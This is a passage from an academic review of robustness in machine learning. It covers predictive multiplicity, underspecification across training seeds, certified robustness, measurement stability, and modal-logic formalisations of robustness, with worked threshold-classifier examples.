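With a baseline threshold of 5 and τ = 0.1, N contains every threshold above 4 and up to 6. Some of these thresholds change the label of the object at 4.6 and others change the label of the object at 5.4, but none changes both. Ambiguity, the share of objects whose label depends on the choice of model, is therefore 20%. Discrepancy, the largest share of labels that a single switch of models could change, is 10%.

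Accuracy limits discrepancy, because two classifiers can disagree on a case only if at least one of them is wrong about it. The share of cases they disagree on is therefore at most the sum of their error rates, which is at most 2 · error(f₀) + τ. The thresholds at 4.5 and 5.5 reach this limit, since each is wrong on 10% of the objects and they disagree on 20%. If a modelling process always returns very accurate classifiers, those classifiers must agree on most cases like the test cases.

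On many real problems, classifiers with similar accuracy disagree far more. Marx and colleagues studied linear classifiers on eight data sets about whether people would be arrested again or fail to appear in court. On COMPAS, one of these data sets, the best classifier had an error rate of 32.7%. Another classifier within one percentage point of it gave 17% of people a different label, and 44% of people got a different label from at least one classifier in that range. This last share, called ambiguity, ranged from 4% to 53% across the eight data sets. In the data on violent re-arrest, ambiguity was 72.9% for African Americans and 37.2% for white people.

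These figures come from a search over all possible linear classifiers. When the researchers trained 1,100 models with different penalties on large weights, they found only 10% ambiguity and 7% discrepancy on COMPAS. Retraining therefore gives a lower limit on multiplicity, and a team that sees little disagreement after retraining a few times has not ruled multiplicity out.

For neural networks no one can search the whole set, so researchers have to sample it. *Rashomon Capacity* (2022) sampled 100 models per data set and found that 38% of the COMPAS cases could get conflicting labels. It attributes this to the models' scores for the classes, which were often so close together that a small change in score was enough to change the label.

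In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 50 networks for each of 20 combinations of medical image dataset and network design. Within each combination, the networks differed only in the random starting weights of their last layer. Only two of the 1,000 networks differed significantly in accuracy from the best network in their combination. But 1.2% of blood cell images with one design, and 50% of breast ultrasounds with another, received a diagnosis that depended on which of the 50 networks was used.

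Two details affect how to read the 50%. In one of the breast-ultrasound groups, the networks' measured accuracies differed by up to 16 points, so "equally accurate" describes that group only loosely. The test still did not detect a difference, which must be partly because there were few test images. The share of images with any disagreement also grows as runs are added, as does the gap between the best and worst seed. Lockfisch and colleagues therefore also report, for each image, the probability that two randomly chosen networks agree, which doesn't grow in this way.

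Larger networks disagreed less when they were also more accurate. On scans of the retina, a larger version of one design raised average accuracy from 86.7% to 91.1%, and the share of images on which all 50 networks agreed rose by 9.9 percentage points. When the larger version was no more accurate, total disagreement hardly changed, although it affected different images. All 50 networks gave some images the same wrong diagnosis, so agreement between runs does not prove that a diagnosis is correct.

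### Equal accuracy, different robustness to inputs

Thresholds of 5 and 4.7 both label all ten objects correctly. If readings can be off by up to 0.3, robust accuracy stays at 100% with the threshold at 5 but falls to 90% with the threshold at 4.7, because the object at 4.6 can then read above 4.7. A team could not tell from the ordinary test that it had kept the less robust classifier.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a modelling process underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on test data from the same source as the training data. This is a problem when the models behave differently on data from other sources, because the process has no way to select the better one.

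A simple example is an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is how fast the disease spreads and D is how many days people stay infectious. Early case counts determine only this rate. It is 0.2 per day both when β = 0.3 and D = 10 and when β = 0.4 and D = 5, so the data can't distinguish the two cases. In the standard model, however, about 30% of the population is infectious at the peak in the first case and about 15% in the second. The forecast a team gets depends on where its fitting procedure starts.

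For neural networks, D'Amour and colleagues repeated the same training process many times, usually changing only the seed, and checked that all the models had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test data. They then ran stress tests, which examine behaviour that the ordinary test leaves out. Some compared subgroups, such as patients with different skin types. Others used altered test images or images from a different source, and a third kind changed one detail of an input to see how the output changed.

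The largest vision experiment used 50 copies of ResNet-50 and 30 of BiT, a larger network that its developers had first trained on another image collection. The table gives average accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
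| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet (everyday objects in unusual settings) | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The altered images are ImageNet's own test photographs at the highest level of damage. The spread in accuracy among the copies is more than twenty times larger on pixelated photographs than on undamaged ones. This can't be an effect of too few test images, because the binomial formula gives a spread of 0.18 points for 50,000 photographs, and the observed spread is 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on undamaged photographs was also almost no help in predicting its accuracy on damaged ones. The extra spread was much smaller on ObjectNet, so underspecification affects some input changes far more than others.

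Predicted labels varied more between runs than accuracy did. Two copies of ResNet-50 disagreed on 16% of the ordinary photographs and on 51% of ObjectNet. Lockfisch and colleagues cite a theoretical result that two runs should disagree about as often as they make errors if the runs, taken together, are well calibrated. This fits the CIFAR-10 networks of Summers and Dinneen, which had an error rate of about 10% and disagreed on 10.7% of photographs. It fits ResNet-50 less well, which had an error rate of 24% but disagreement of only 16%, so measuring disagreement still requires comparing the runs directly.

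The effect also appeared in medical imaging and language models. Ten copies of a network that detects eye disease did about equally well on images from the cameras used in training. Their scores were more spread out on images from a new type of camera, though this test had only 287 images. D'Amour and colleagues also made 100 versions of BERT, with 20 fine-tuning runs for each of five pretraining runs. All of them worked out which person a pronoun referred to with an accuracy between 96.0 and 96.5%, but they reacted quite differently when the researchers changed the pronoun's gender. The correlation between the change in each model's answer and the actual share of women in the profession mentioned ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

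D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a failure that every training run shares. Their example of a shared failure is skin-lesion classifiers that rely on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious spots. The marks predict cancer in the training images, so training for accuracy will teach every copy to use them, and retraining would show no variation.

### Certified robustness across seeds

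Le and Cao's ten networks for classifying digits had nearly the same accuracy, but the share of test digits with a robustness certificate differed by up to 83 percentage points between the best and worst networks, depending on the limit on pixel changes. Le and Cao repeated the experiment with images of the surface of Mars, where the task is to detect frost.

| Images | Largest pixel change | Average share certified | Standard deviation between seeds | Correlation between two halves of the test images |
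|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points | 98.9% |
| Digits | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points | 98.6% |
| Digits | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points | 96.6% |
| Mars | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 points | 83.4% |
| Mars | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 points | 31.1% |
| Mars | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points | 73.3% |

The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.057 points for the digits and 0.198 for Mars. Certified robustness therefore varied up to about 500 times as much as accuracy for the digits and 60 times as much for Mars.

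These ratios exaggerate the contrast somewhat. Le and Cao stopped training each network once it reached a set accuracy on the test images, 99.4% for digits and 84% for Mars, so the accuracies were bound to be close. The certified share also falls steeply as the limit grows, from 82% at 0.006 to 22% at 0.008. A spread of 29 points therefore corresponds to a difference of only about 0.001, or a seventh of the limit, in the pixel change that a typical network withstands.

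Some of the spread may also come from the proofs instead of the networks. The proof software had five minutes for each digit, and a digit counted as uncertified if the time ran out. A network may be as robust as another but harder to verify, and the experiment can't separate the two causes.

The last column is strong evidence that the digit result is not noise and that the seeds produced networks that differ in how much robustness the software can prove. Jordan found almost no correlation between a seed's accuracy on one half of a test set and its accuracy on the other half. For certified robustness on digits, the correlation was at least 96.6%, so a network that did well on 50 digits also did well on 50 others. The evidence is weaker for Mars, where the spread at most of the limits tested was about 5 or 6 points, not much more than chance would produce with 100 images.

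Le and Cao object to keeping the seed with the most certificates, because that treats the seed as one more setting to tune and the choice may not carry over to new images. The objection seems too strong for a team that wants to release one digit classifier and repeats the check on fresh digits, because a certificate applies to a particular network, not to the process that produced it. It is a good objection to claims about training methods. Le and Cao list 11 papers, including the one on LipNeXt, that reported improvements in certified robustness of 2 to 10 points without confidence intervals. Those papers used other networks and data, so the spreads in the table may not apply to them, but a reader can't tell without repeated runs.

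### Robust models from an unstable process, and the reverse

A learning algorithm could ignore its data and return, depending on the seed, either a classifier that always answers class 0 or one that always answers class 1. Changing an input never changes either classifier's answer, so both pass any test of whether the label stays the same when the input changes. But a new seed can change the predicted labels of all ten objects in the test set. Accuracy would still be 50%, because the test set has five objects of each class. With eight objects of class 0 and two of class 1, it would be 80% or 20%, depending on the seed.

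Even when every run produces an accurate classifier that is robust to input errors, changing the seed can change the predictions. Suppose two instruments measure every object, and their readings have been equal in all the data collected so far. Both read 1, 2 or 3 for objects in class 0 and 7, 8 or 9 for objects in class 1. The seed determines which instrument the algorithm uses, with a threshold of 5. Either classifier labels all these objects correctly under any reading error smaller than 2, so accuracy and robust accuracy are both 100% in every run. Now suppose a new site sends an object that measures 1 on the first instrument and 9 on the second. Runs that use the first instrument put it in class 0, and runs that use the second put it in class 1. No reading error smaller than 4 would change either answer.

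Robustness to input changes implies a limited form of robustness to changes in the modelling process. If two runs each have a robust accuracy of at least 1 − r on the same test set, then on at least a fraction 1 − 2r of the cases both give the correct label to the original input and to every allowed change of it, so they agree on all of these inputs. This doesn't cover objects like the one from the new site. It also requires high robust accuracy in both runs, and a team that has trained only one model can't know whether a second run would have it.

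The reverse case, a model that is stable under retraining but not robust to changes in its inputs, is easier to build. If a programmer writes the threshold 5 into the code, changing the seed, hyperparameters or training set does not affect it. The model's results are perfectly stable under retraining, but its robust accuracy at ε = 0.5 is still 80%. If every object measured between 4.8 and 5.2, its accuracy could be 100% and its robust accuracy zero.

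Simple models can give stable results when retrained and still be vulnerable to small input changes. Jordan trained a regularised linear model on CIFAR-10 repeatedly, and its accuracy had a standard deviation below 0.01 points. Yet linear image classifiers are vulnerable to attacks that change thousands of pixels slightly in the harmful direction. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, prove a similar weakness for rule lists, which apply if-then rules in order. If the first rule is "if feature 1 is present, answer class 0", an attacker can make the list get every class 1 case wrong by adding that one feature.

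Hsu and colleagues describe such models as fragile but also stable, because a penalty on complexity tends to stabilise learning. Their support for stability is partly indirect, since they cite Bousquet and Elisseeff's result for regularised learning, which covers a family of smooth methods but not rule lists. The vulnerability theorem applies directly to the models they describe.

Hsu and colleagues mainly argue that disagreement between models that perform almost equally well can help against attacks. On the attacked inputs, the error rates of the targeted model and another model can differ by at most the share of those inputs on which the two disagree. A replacement that always agrees with the targeted model makes the same errors, but a sufficiently different one may get the attacked inputs right. Hsu and colleagues call the option of switching to such a model reactive robustness. In their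 experiments with small decision trees, the trees whose predictions differed most from the best tree's were the most accurate on inputs designed to fool the best tree.

Switching to a different model does not always protect against an attack. Suppose an attacker moves every object by 0.6 in the harmful direction, and the team replaces the threshold at 5.5 with the one at 4.5. The old classifier misclassifies the objects at 5.4 and 6, the new one misclassifies those at 4 and 4.6, and both are 80% accurate. Hsu and colleagues warn that switching between models offers little protection when their boundaries are shifted copies of each other. They also cite evidence that attacks often transfer between models, and they found that publishing many different near-equal models makes it easier to reconstruct the training data.

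Small changes in the data can change which model is chosen from the near-equal set even when the set itself is stable. If K of the n training cases change, each classifier's error rate moves by at most K/n, so a classifier whose error rate was within τ of the best before the change is within τ + 2K/n of the best after it. When Hsu and colleagues altered 6% of the cases in four data sets, more than 80% of the near-equal trees remained in the set under this wider tolerance.

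### The same quantity from different models

Žliobaitė (2026), in *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, puts the difference between the two kinds of robustness in a pair of formulas. The setting is models that act as measuring instruments, for example by estimating temperature from other sensors. Robustness, as Žliobaitė uses the word, keeps the model fixed and changes its input:

m(x) ≈ m(x + δ) for every model m and every δ in Δ

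Here Δ is the set of allowed changes. Measurement stability keeps the quantity fixed and changes the learning run:

m₁(φ₁(o), c) ≈ m₂(φ₂(o), c) for every m₁ and m₂ in M, every o and every c

Here o is the thing observed, such as the air at a certain hour, and φ₁(o) and φ₂(o) are the features of o that the first and second models receive. The context c can be anything that doesn't change what the quantity means, such as the season. M is the set of acceptable models that the same learning process could have produced for this quantity. The sign ≈ allows a harmless change of scale, such as Celsius to Fahrenheit.

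A modelling process can satisfy one formula and fail the other, for example if it can produce classifiers with thresholds of 4.5 and 5.5. Both classifiers are robust to input errors smaller than 0.1, because such errors don't change their labels on any of the ten objects. But the classifiers disagree on the classes of 4.6 and 5.4, so the class is not a stable measurement.

Both formulas fit Freiesleben and Grote's definition. The target is the model's output, and the modifier is either the input or the learning run. Žliobaitė's version compares every pair of models instead of treating one run as the original. Yu and Kumbier's approach is similar in this respect, but Žliobaitė's is stricter because it fails if even one pair disagrees.

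To show that the problem occurs with real data, Žliobaitė trained two linear models to estimate temperature from an air-quality data set. Both used absolute and relative humidity. One also used the carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxides sensors, and the other used the hydrocarbon and nitrogen dioxide sensors. The training data were the earliest 60% of the readings, and the test data were the latest 20%, with a gap in between so that conditions would have changed.

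The two models had similar errors on both sets of data. Their confidence intervals were about equally reliable, and random noise in the sensor readings worsened both models at about the same rate. But the difference between their estimates depended on the true temperature, so it wasn't just scatter around zero. Two thermometers that differed like this could not replace each other in a series of records.

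The experiment shows little more than that such a pair exists. It has only two models, and Žliobaitė chose their sensors so that both would be accurate while relying on different evidence. Linear regression has no random seed, so the variation comes from the choice of sensors, not from repeated training runs. The linear form may also be part of the cause. Absolute and relative humidity together determine temperature, but the relationship is nonlinear, and two linear approximations to it will tend to err differently at different temperatures.

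Žliobaitė also argues that when two acceptable models disagree, the framework gives no reason to call one valid and the other invalid. That makes sense for a quantity nobody can observe directly. Here the data set contains the actual temperature, so we can check which model is closer at each temperature. Measurement stability is most useful when such a check is impossible and a team has to train several models and compare them. Even then, Žliobaitė notes, models can agree with each other and still be inaccurate.

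### When variation between runs is harmless

One reply is that variation between runs doesn't matter as long as average performance stays the same. *Calibrated Chaos* (2023), the first version of Jordan's paper, called the variation "harmless and inevitable" in its subtitle. The later version dropped that title but kept the main evidence, which is strong.

Jordan asked whether seeds with higher test accuracy produce better networks or whether they only happen to suit the 10,000 test photographs. One photograph got the correct label from 36.2% of the 60,000 networks and another from 60.7%. If these successes were independent, 21.97% of the networks would have labelled both correctly, and the actual figure was 21.83%. Nearly every pair of test photographs behaved like this. If p is the share of networks that get a photograph wrong, independence predicts that accuracy on n photographs varies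 between runs with a variance of

(1/n²) · (sum of p(1 − p) over all n photographs)

For CIFAR-10 this gives a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the observed one was 0.149. The small remainder estimates how much the networks differ in accuracy on unlimited new photographs of the same kind:

√(0.149² − 0.145²) ≈ 0.03 points

The best and worst seeds were 1.4 points apart on the test set, but almost all of that gap would disappear on new photographs. Jordan got a similar figure of 0.034 points for ImageNet.

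The reply therefore holds when a model makes many small decisions, only the total number of errors matters, and new cases resemble the training data. For example, the owner of a program that sorts holiday photographs has no reason to prefer one seed over another, and training ten more networks to pick the best would waste computation. The reply also holds for a team that wants to report the expected accuracy of a training method, provided the team averages over enough runs.

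Jordan found two exceptions, unstable training and a change in the data. When BERT was fine-tuned to recognise paraphrases, the estimated standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.21 points for the smaller version of the model and 2.08 for the larger, so picking the best of several runs of the larger version does give a better model. On a collection of sketches of ImageNet's objects, the standard deviation rose to 0.257 points, more than seven times the figure for ordinary photographs. D'Amour and colleagues found much larger spreads on damaged photographs. Average performance on familiar data is a poor guide to these cases, so if a model will meet new conditions, several runs need to be tested under those conditions.

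Individual labels can matter even when the average is perfectly stable. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) mentions software that takes a model's predictions as input. Replacing the model with an equally accurate one changes some of those predictions and can disrupt the software. With networks like those of Summers and Dinneen, one label in ten would change at each replacement.

The objection has more weight when the label decides what happens to a person. If one model rates a defendant as likely to be arrested again and an equally accurate model doesn't, it doesn't help the defendant that both models make the same number of errors. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), a review of this research, describes the problem as arbitrariness in the selection of models. A defender of the reply can point out that every imperfect model harms somebody, and that if a random seed determines who is harmed,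 at least nobody chose them deliberately. Variety can also be useful, because if all employers used the same model, the same applicants would be turned down everywhere. This supports different employers using different models, but it doesn't give any one employer a reason for rejecting a particular applicant.

Disagreement between runs is also useful information, which a team loses if it trains only one model. Lockfisch and colleagues tested groups of networks that give no diagnosis when too few of them agree. This improved accuracy and stability, and they recommend that human experts review the images left without a diagnosis. Marx and colleagues suggest giving people with conflicting predictions the more favourable result, or not using the model at all.

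Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, argue that the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report performance for specific persons as well as for whole data sets, and that a system performs badly for a person on whom equally good models disagree. They propose that providers retrain their models, compute how much the models conflict for each person, and give that information to the organisations that use the system. They base their argument on the wording and purpose of the Act, without court decisions to support it. The method doesn't require a special kind of model, but it does require enough computing power to train several.

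A stable average is also not enough for scientific measurement. If a research group retrains its temperature model halfway through a study, a systematic difference between the two versions can look like a change in the climate. Žliobaitė accepts that models without measurement stability may still work well for prediction, ranking or decision support, but advises against treating their outputs as measurements.

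## Robustness stated in modal logic

Most of the definitions so far require something to hold in every case similar to the actual one, whether those cases are altered photographs, retrained networks or rounded weights. Modal logic, the branch of logic that deals with necessity and possibility, has a symbol for this requirement. A model in this logic has a set of states, a relation that fixes which states are similar to each other, and a record of which statements are true in each state. The formula □φ ("box φ") is true in a state if φ is true in every similar state, and ◇φ ("diamond φ") is true if φ is true in at least one similar state.

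Hornischer (2025), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, applies this to classifiers. In his simplest version, the states are inputs, the basic statements are the labels that the classifier assigns, and two inputs are similar if they are less than ε apart:

□φ is true at s if φ is true at every s′ with d(s, s′) < ε

Let φ be "the classifier assigns class 0", with the threshold at 5 and ε = 0.5. Then φ is true at both 4 and 4.6, but □φ is true only at 4, because 4.6 is within ε of the threshold. This is local robustness in a different notation, which becomes more useful when the states are something other than inputs.

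### What the states are

Hornischer also allows a state to include choices from the modelling process, such as the prepared data, the architecture, the hyperparameters and the training algorithm. A simpler state pairs a set of weights with an input. For the threshold classifier, this is a pair (t, x). Suppose two states are similar if their thresholds and their inputs each differ by less than 0.3. The classifier assigns class 0 in the state (5, 4.6), and moving only t or only x by less than 0.3 can't change that. But it assigns class 1 in the similar state (4.75, 4.8), so "class 0" is not robust at (5, 4.6). A team that tested the two kinds of change separately would miss this.

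In *Towards Logical Specification of Statistical Machine Learning*, Kawamoto (2019) uses whole test sets as states, so that formulas can be about accuracy, which a single input does not have. In the paper's example, a classifier labels a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after someone adds slight noise. The final definition of robustness allows a small share of such errors and counts only altered photographs in which a human still sees a panda. Kawamoto first considers requiring that no panda photograph ever be labelled a gibbon under small noise, but this is too strict, because it allows no errors and counts photographs too distorted for people to recognise the panda.

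Kawamoto (2020), in *An Epistemic Approach to the Formal Specification of Statistical Machine Learning*, then fixes how to compare test sets. Writing K for the box, the condition is

K φ is true in test set w if φ is true in every test set w′ with W(w, w′) ≤ ε

W is the largest distance within any pair when the inputs of w are matched with those of w′ to make that distance as small as possible. For a system that detects pedestrians, K(recall ≥ 90%) means that the system finds at least nine in ten of the pedestrians a human can see, however noise of up to ε alters the photographs. K(precision ≥ 90%) means that at least nine in ten of its alarms are real under the same noise, which matters because a false alarm can make a car brake suddenly. Every test set is similar to itself, so each formula also implies the same performance without noise.

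Kawamoto adds an operator, Δ, for data preparation. Δφ is true in a test set if φ is true after someone has prepared that test set in a particular way, for example by cleaning it. The operator can express the experiment in which Rewolinski and Yu applied one decision rule to 19 students' versions of the same medical data, but not their second experiment, in which they retrained the model, because Kawamoto assumes the classifier is already trained.

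The states in the logic of Pichler and Tagliaferri are single inputs again, but there need not be a distance between them. The model instead includes a family of sets of inputs, called open sets, which serve as neighbourhoods. With ℛ for the box:

ℛφ is true at s if some open set contains s and φ is true throughout that set

In their example, a classifier has labelled five images as the digit 8 and three as the digit 7. A person marks the three clearest 8s as robust. The smallest suitable family then has three open sets: the empty set, the three clear 8s, and all eight images. "It is an 8" is therefore robust at the three clear images but not at the two untidy ones. Pichler and Tagliaferri also define a connective, "robustly implies", which holds between φ and ψ when φ is robust at some input and ψ is true at every input where φ is robust. In the example, "8" robustly implies "has two clear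 circles", even though an untidy 8 with an open loop lacks them. "7" robustly implies nothing, because the person marked no 7 as robust.

Here robustness depends largely on which objects the person has marked. If someone marked only 1, 2 and 3 of the ten test objects as clear cases of class 0, the object at 4 would not be robustly in class 0, although it keeps its label under every change smaller than 1. No object would be robustly in class 1, not even the one at 9. Pichler and Tagliaferri suggest training the classifier on the extra labels so that it learns a core region inside each class. But someone would still have to test whether small changes leave the labels in that region unchanged.

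### Searches that could support either conclusion

Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*, use modal logic for conclusions about learning algorithms. Their states are collections of logs, which record everything about a hyperparameter search, including its range, seeds and results. They use two operators. ◇ₜp means that someone could bring about p with certainty by running searches that take an expected time of at most t, and Bp means that a researcher who reads the logs concludes p. A way of drawing conclusions is safe from deception if, for every p,

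¬(◇ₜBp ∧ ◇ₜB¬p)

In words, it must not be possible to lead the researcher to p with one choice of searches and to the opposite of p with another.

Cooper and colleagues give an example comparing two optimisers for training an image classifier on CIFAR-10. SGD uses the same step size for every weight, while Adam adapts the step size to each weight. When the hyperparameter search varied only the learning rate and left Adam's other settings at their defaults, SGD was more accurate. When the search also varied a small constant in Adam's formula, the two were about equally accurate. Each result looked statistically sound on its own. Cooper and colleagues argue that ordinary statistics can't resolve this conflict, because researchers don't draw their search ranges at random from any known distribution.

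The earlier comparison between the threshold classifier and the technician's rule at two sites has the same defect, because the winner depends on which values of *a* the search includes.

To model the worst case, Cooper and colleagues imagine a demon, after Descartes, that can run any search with any seed and delete any log. It can't predict which random numbers a seed will produce. The defence is a more sceptical researcher, whose conclusions B* are defined by

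B*p = Bp ∧ ¬◇ₜB¬p

The sceptical researcher concludes p only if the logs support p and no search within the time limit could have led an ordinary researcher to conclude ¬p. To deceive the sceptic, the demon would need to get both B*p and B*¬p. This is impossible, because B*p requires that no search could lead an ordinary researcher to ¬p, and B*¬p requires that some search could. A researcher who never concludes anything also can't be deceived, so the condition ensures consistency, not truth. Cooper and colleagues don't guarantee that the sceptic's conclusion about which algorithm is better is correct.

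Checking every possible search is usually impractical, so they offer a version for random search, which tries hyperparameters drawn at random. The researcher runs K · R trials, splits them into R groups of K, and accepts only conclusions that all the groups support. If no permitted search distribution makes any setting more than e^γ times as likely as another permitted distribution does, this is safe when

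R ≥ √(t · e^(γK) / K)

The number of training runs the honest researcher needs therefore grows only with the square root of t, the number the demon has. With t = 10,000, K = 10 and γ = 0.1, 53 groups, or 530 runs, are enough. With γ = 1, the researcher would need about 47,000 runs, more than the demon has. The guarantee is practical only if everyone agrees closely on the search range beforehand.

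In their own experiment, Cooper and colleagues relaxed the rule. They drew 11 logs at random 10,000 times and took the majority conclusion each time. In 78.8% of the draws, the conclusion was that SGD did not outperform Adam. A researcher would accept this if they required 75% agreement but would conclude nothing if they required 80%.

### A behaviour that is robust wherever it occurs

The formula □φ concerns one state. A user who wants to rely on a classifier for new inputs needs the behaviour to be robust wherever the classifier shows it, which means that

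φ → □φ

must be true in every state. Hornischer calls such a behaviour globally robust, and proves that this is very hard to achieve. Suppose that the states are connected, meaning that a chain of similar states leads from any state to any other. Then a globally robust behaviour occurs in every state or in none.

To prove this, suppose φ is true in a state s and false in a state s′. There is a chain s₀, s₁, …, sₙ that starts at s and ends at s′, in which each state is similar to the next. Since φ is true in s₀ and globally robust, it is true in every state similar to s₀, including s₁. By the same reasoning, φ is true in s₂, and so on up to sₙ, which is s′. But φ is false in s′, so no such pair of states can exist.

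Suppose the inputs are all numbers from 0 to 10, ε = 0.5, and the classifier assigns class 0 to numbers below 5. If "class 0" were globally robust, then because it holds at 1, it would also hold at 1.4, then at 1.8, and eventually at 9. But it holds at 4.6 and not at 5, so it is not robust at 4.6. Moving the threshold would only change where robustness fails. For images, Hornischer assumes that one realistic image can change gradually into any other without becoming unrealistic, and he divides this change into steps smaller than ε. He compares the proof to an argument by the philosopher Timothy Williamson about someone who feels cold at dawn and hot at noon. If feeling cold always meant knowing that one feels cold, and such knowledge required still feeling cold a millisecond later, the person would still feel cold at noon.

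The theorem does not apply to robust accuracy, which is calculated only over the test objects, as a share of them. If the ten test objects are the only states, ε determines which of them are connected. At ε = 0.5 no two objects are similar, so every behaviour is trivially robust because there is nothing to compare. At ε = 0.7, 4 is similar to 4.6 and 5.4 is similar to 6, and the labels agree within each pair. "Class 0" is then globally robust although only half the objects have it. At ε = 0.9, 4.6 is also similar to 5.4, and global robustness fails. The theorem is not a problem when wide gaps separate the classes, but Hornischer points out that in many real tasks, cases of different classes lie within ε of each other.

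### The general theorem and three ways out

Hornischer's main theorem doesn't assume connected states or any particular definition of similarity. It concerns a set of trusted behaviours, those that users may rely on, and four principles that look reasonable:

- Factivity: □φ → φ. A behaviour that is robust in a state occurs in that state.
- Robustness: φ → □φ for every trusted φ.
- Countermodels: if a trusted φ is false in some state, there is a state somewhere in which □¬φ is true. A classifier that doesn't call every image a 7 should have at least one image, such as a completely black one, that is robustly not a 7.
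- Moore-closure: if φ is trusted, so is "φ or □¬φ". This compound statement means that no small change can trick the classifier into φ when it doesn't already show φ.

Together they imply that ◇φ and □φ are equivalent for every trusted φ. If one similar state shows a trusted behaviour, all similar states do, so a trusted behaviour has no decision boundary.

To see why, suppose a trusted φ is false in one state but true in a similar one. Then "φ or □¬φ" is false in the first state. By Moore-closure this compound statement is trusted, so by Countermodels it is robustly false in some state. In that state, "not φ" and "□¬φ is false" are both robust. By Factivity, □¬φ is false there. But □¬φ is also true there because "not φ" is robust, which is a contradiction. Hornischer adapted the proof from Fitch's paradox, an argument that if every truth can be known, every truth is already known.

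So we must either give up at least one principle or accept that trusted behaviours have no boundaries. Hornischer considers three definitions of the box. The uniform definition uses a fixed ε. It satisfies all four principles when the trusted behaviours are the globally robust ones, so it allows no boundary within a connected group of inputs. The non-uniform definition requires only that φ be true within some distance greater than zero, which may differ from input to input. The probabilistic definition requires that φ be true with a probability above τ at a state drawn at random near s. The table applies all three to the threshold classifier, with ε = 0.5 for the uniform definition. For the probabilistic one, τ = 0.7 and the random error is equally likely to be anything from −0.5 to 0.5.

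| Input | Label | Robust under the uniform definition? | Under the non-uniform one? | Under the probabilistic one? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | yes | yes | yes (100%) |
| 4.6 | 0 | no | yes | yes (90%) |
| 4.9 | 0 | no | yes | no (60%) |
| 5 | 1 | no | no | no (50%) |
| 5.4 | 1 | no | yes | yes (90%) |

Under the non-uniform definition, "class 0" is robust at every input below 5, however close to 5, so it is globally robust even though it has a boundary. The Countermodels principle fails because "class 0 or robustly not class 0" is false only at exactly 5, and so is robustly false nowhere. The definition has the advantage that robustness does not depend on which of the usual measures of distance between images is used. But it is too weak, as Hornischer admits. A typical neural network computes a score that changes continuously with the input. If it answers "stop sign" whenever the score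 is above 0.9, then small enough changes to an input it labels "stop sign" never change the answer. Every such network is therefore robust in recognising stop signs, regardless of its training. Requiring a minimum safe distance brings back the uniform definition.

The probabilistic definition lies between them. "Class 0" is not globally robust in the table, since it fails at 4.9. But suppose the instrument is exactly right half the time and otherwise errs at random as before. Every input then keeps its label with a probability of at least 75%, and both classes become globally robust. The chain argument no longer works, because a similar state with a different label does not matter if it is improbable enough. Hornischer also uses this definition for language models, which choose their words partly at random. A model robustly mentions Paris in reply to a question about Paris if it does so with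 a probability above τ.

This seems the most natural definition for random seeds. The earlier condition that nearly every run should reach an accuracy of c is almost the same as a probabilistic box around "accuracy ≥ c", with τ just below 1. But two statements can each be robust without their conjunction being robust. When the learning algorithm picks its threshold at random between 3 and 7, it labels each of the objects at 4.6 and 5.4 correctly in 60% of runs. With τ = 0.5, each correct label is robust, but "both labels are correct" is not, because it holds in only 20% of runs.

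### Settings of the modelling process as states

Hornischer proves the chain theorem for any connected similarity relation, so it applies to the modelling process too. Here the states are values of the hyperparameter a, which fixes where in the gap from 3 to 7 the threshold lies, and two values are similar if they differ by less than 0.05. Let φ be "accuracy is at least 90%". If φ is robust wherever it is true, then it is true for all values of a or for none. Accuracy reaches 90% at a = 0.5 but not at a = 0.2, so φ must be true at some value and false at a similar one. For example, accuracy is 90% at a = 0.74 and 80% at a = 0.76.

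This obstacle applies to continuous hyperparameters in general. A learning rate of zero leaves a network at its random starting weights, and some larger learning rate produces a good classifier. Any accuracy level between those of the two networks is therefore fragile at some learning rate. Training sets of the same size are also connected, because replacing one example at a time can turn any one into any other. Replacing the training point 3 with 4.9 moves the threshold from 5 to 5.95 and lowers accuracy from 100% to 90%. Replacing the point 7 with another 9 then moves the threshold to 6.45 and lowers accuracy to 80%, so "at least 90%" was not robust at the training set produced by the first replacement.

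A modelling process that reaches 90% at every setting is what a team wants, whereas a classifier that assigns the same label to every input is useless. The theorem is a problem only if the states include settings that do badly. A team can leave those settings out, but, as with any choice of domain, it needs a reason other than the result.

A definition relative to one baseline, like Freiesleben and Grote's, avoids the theorem because it requires □φ only at the baseline. If two values of a are similar when they differ by at most 0.2, □φ is true at a = 0.5 but false at a = 0.7, where the similar values run up to 0.9 and accuracy falls to 80%. The team that chose 0.5 makes no claim about starting from 0.7, so the chain stops after one step. A team with no reason to start from 0.5 can claim robustness only if every reasonable setting reaches 90%. Yu and Kumbier's account suits this second case.

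Allowing gradual change also avoids it. For every a from 0 to 1, changing a by less than 0.05 changes accuracy by at most ten points. These small changes can add up, and accuracy varies from 70% to 100% over the whole range. Bousquet and Elisseeff's error stability has the same form, since it limits each change in the error rate and doesn't require the rate to stay on one side of a threshold.

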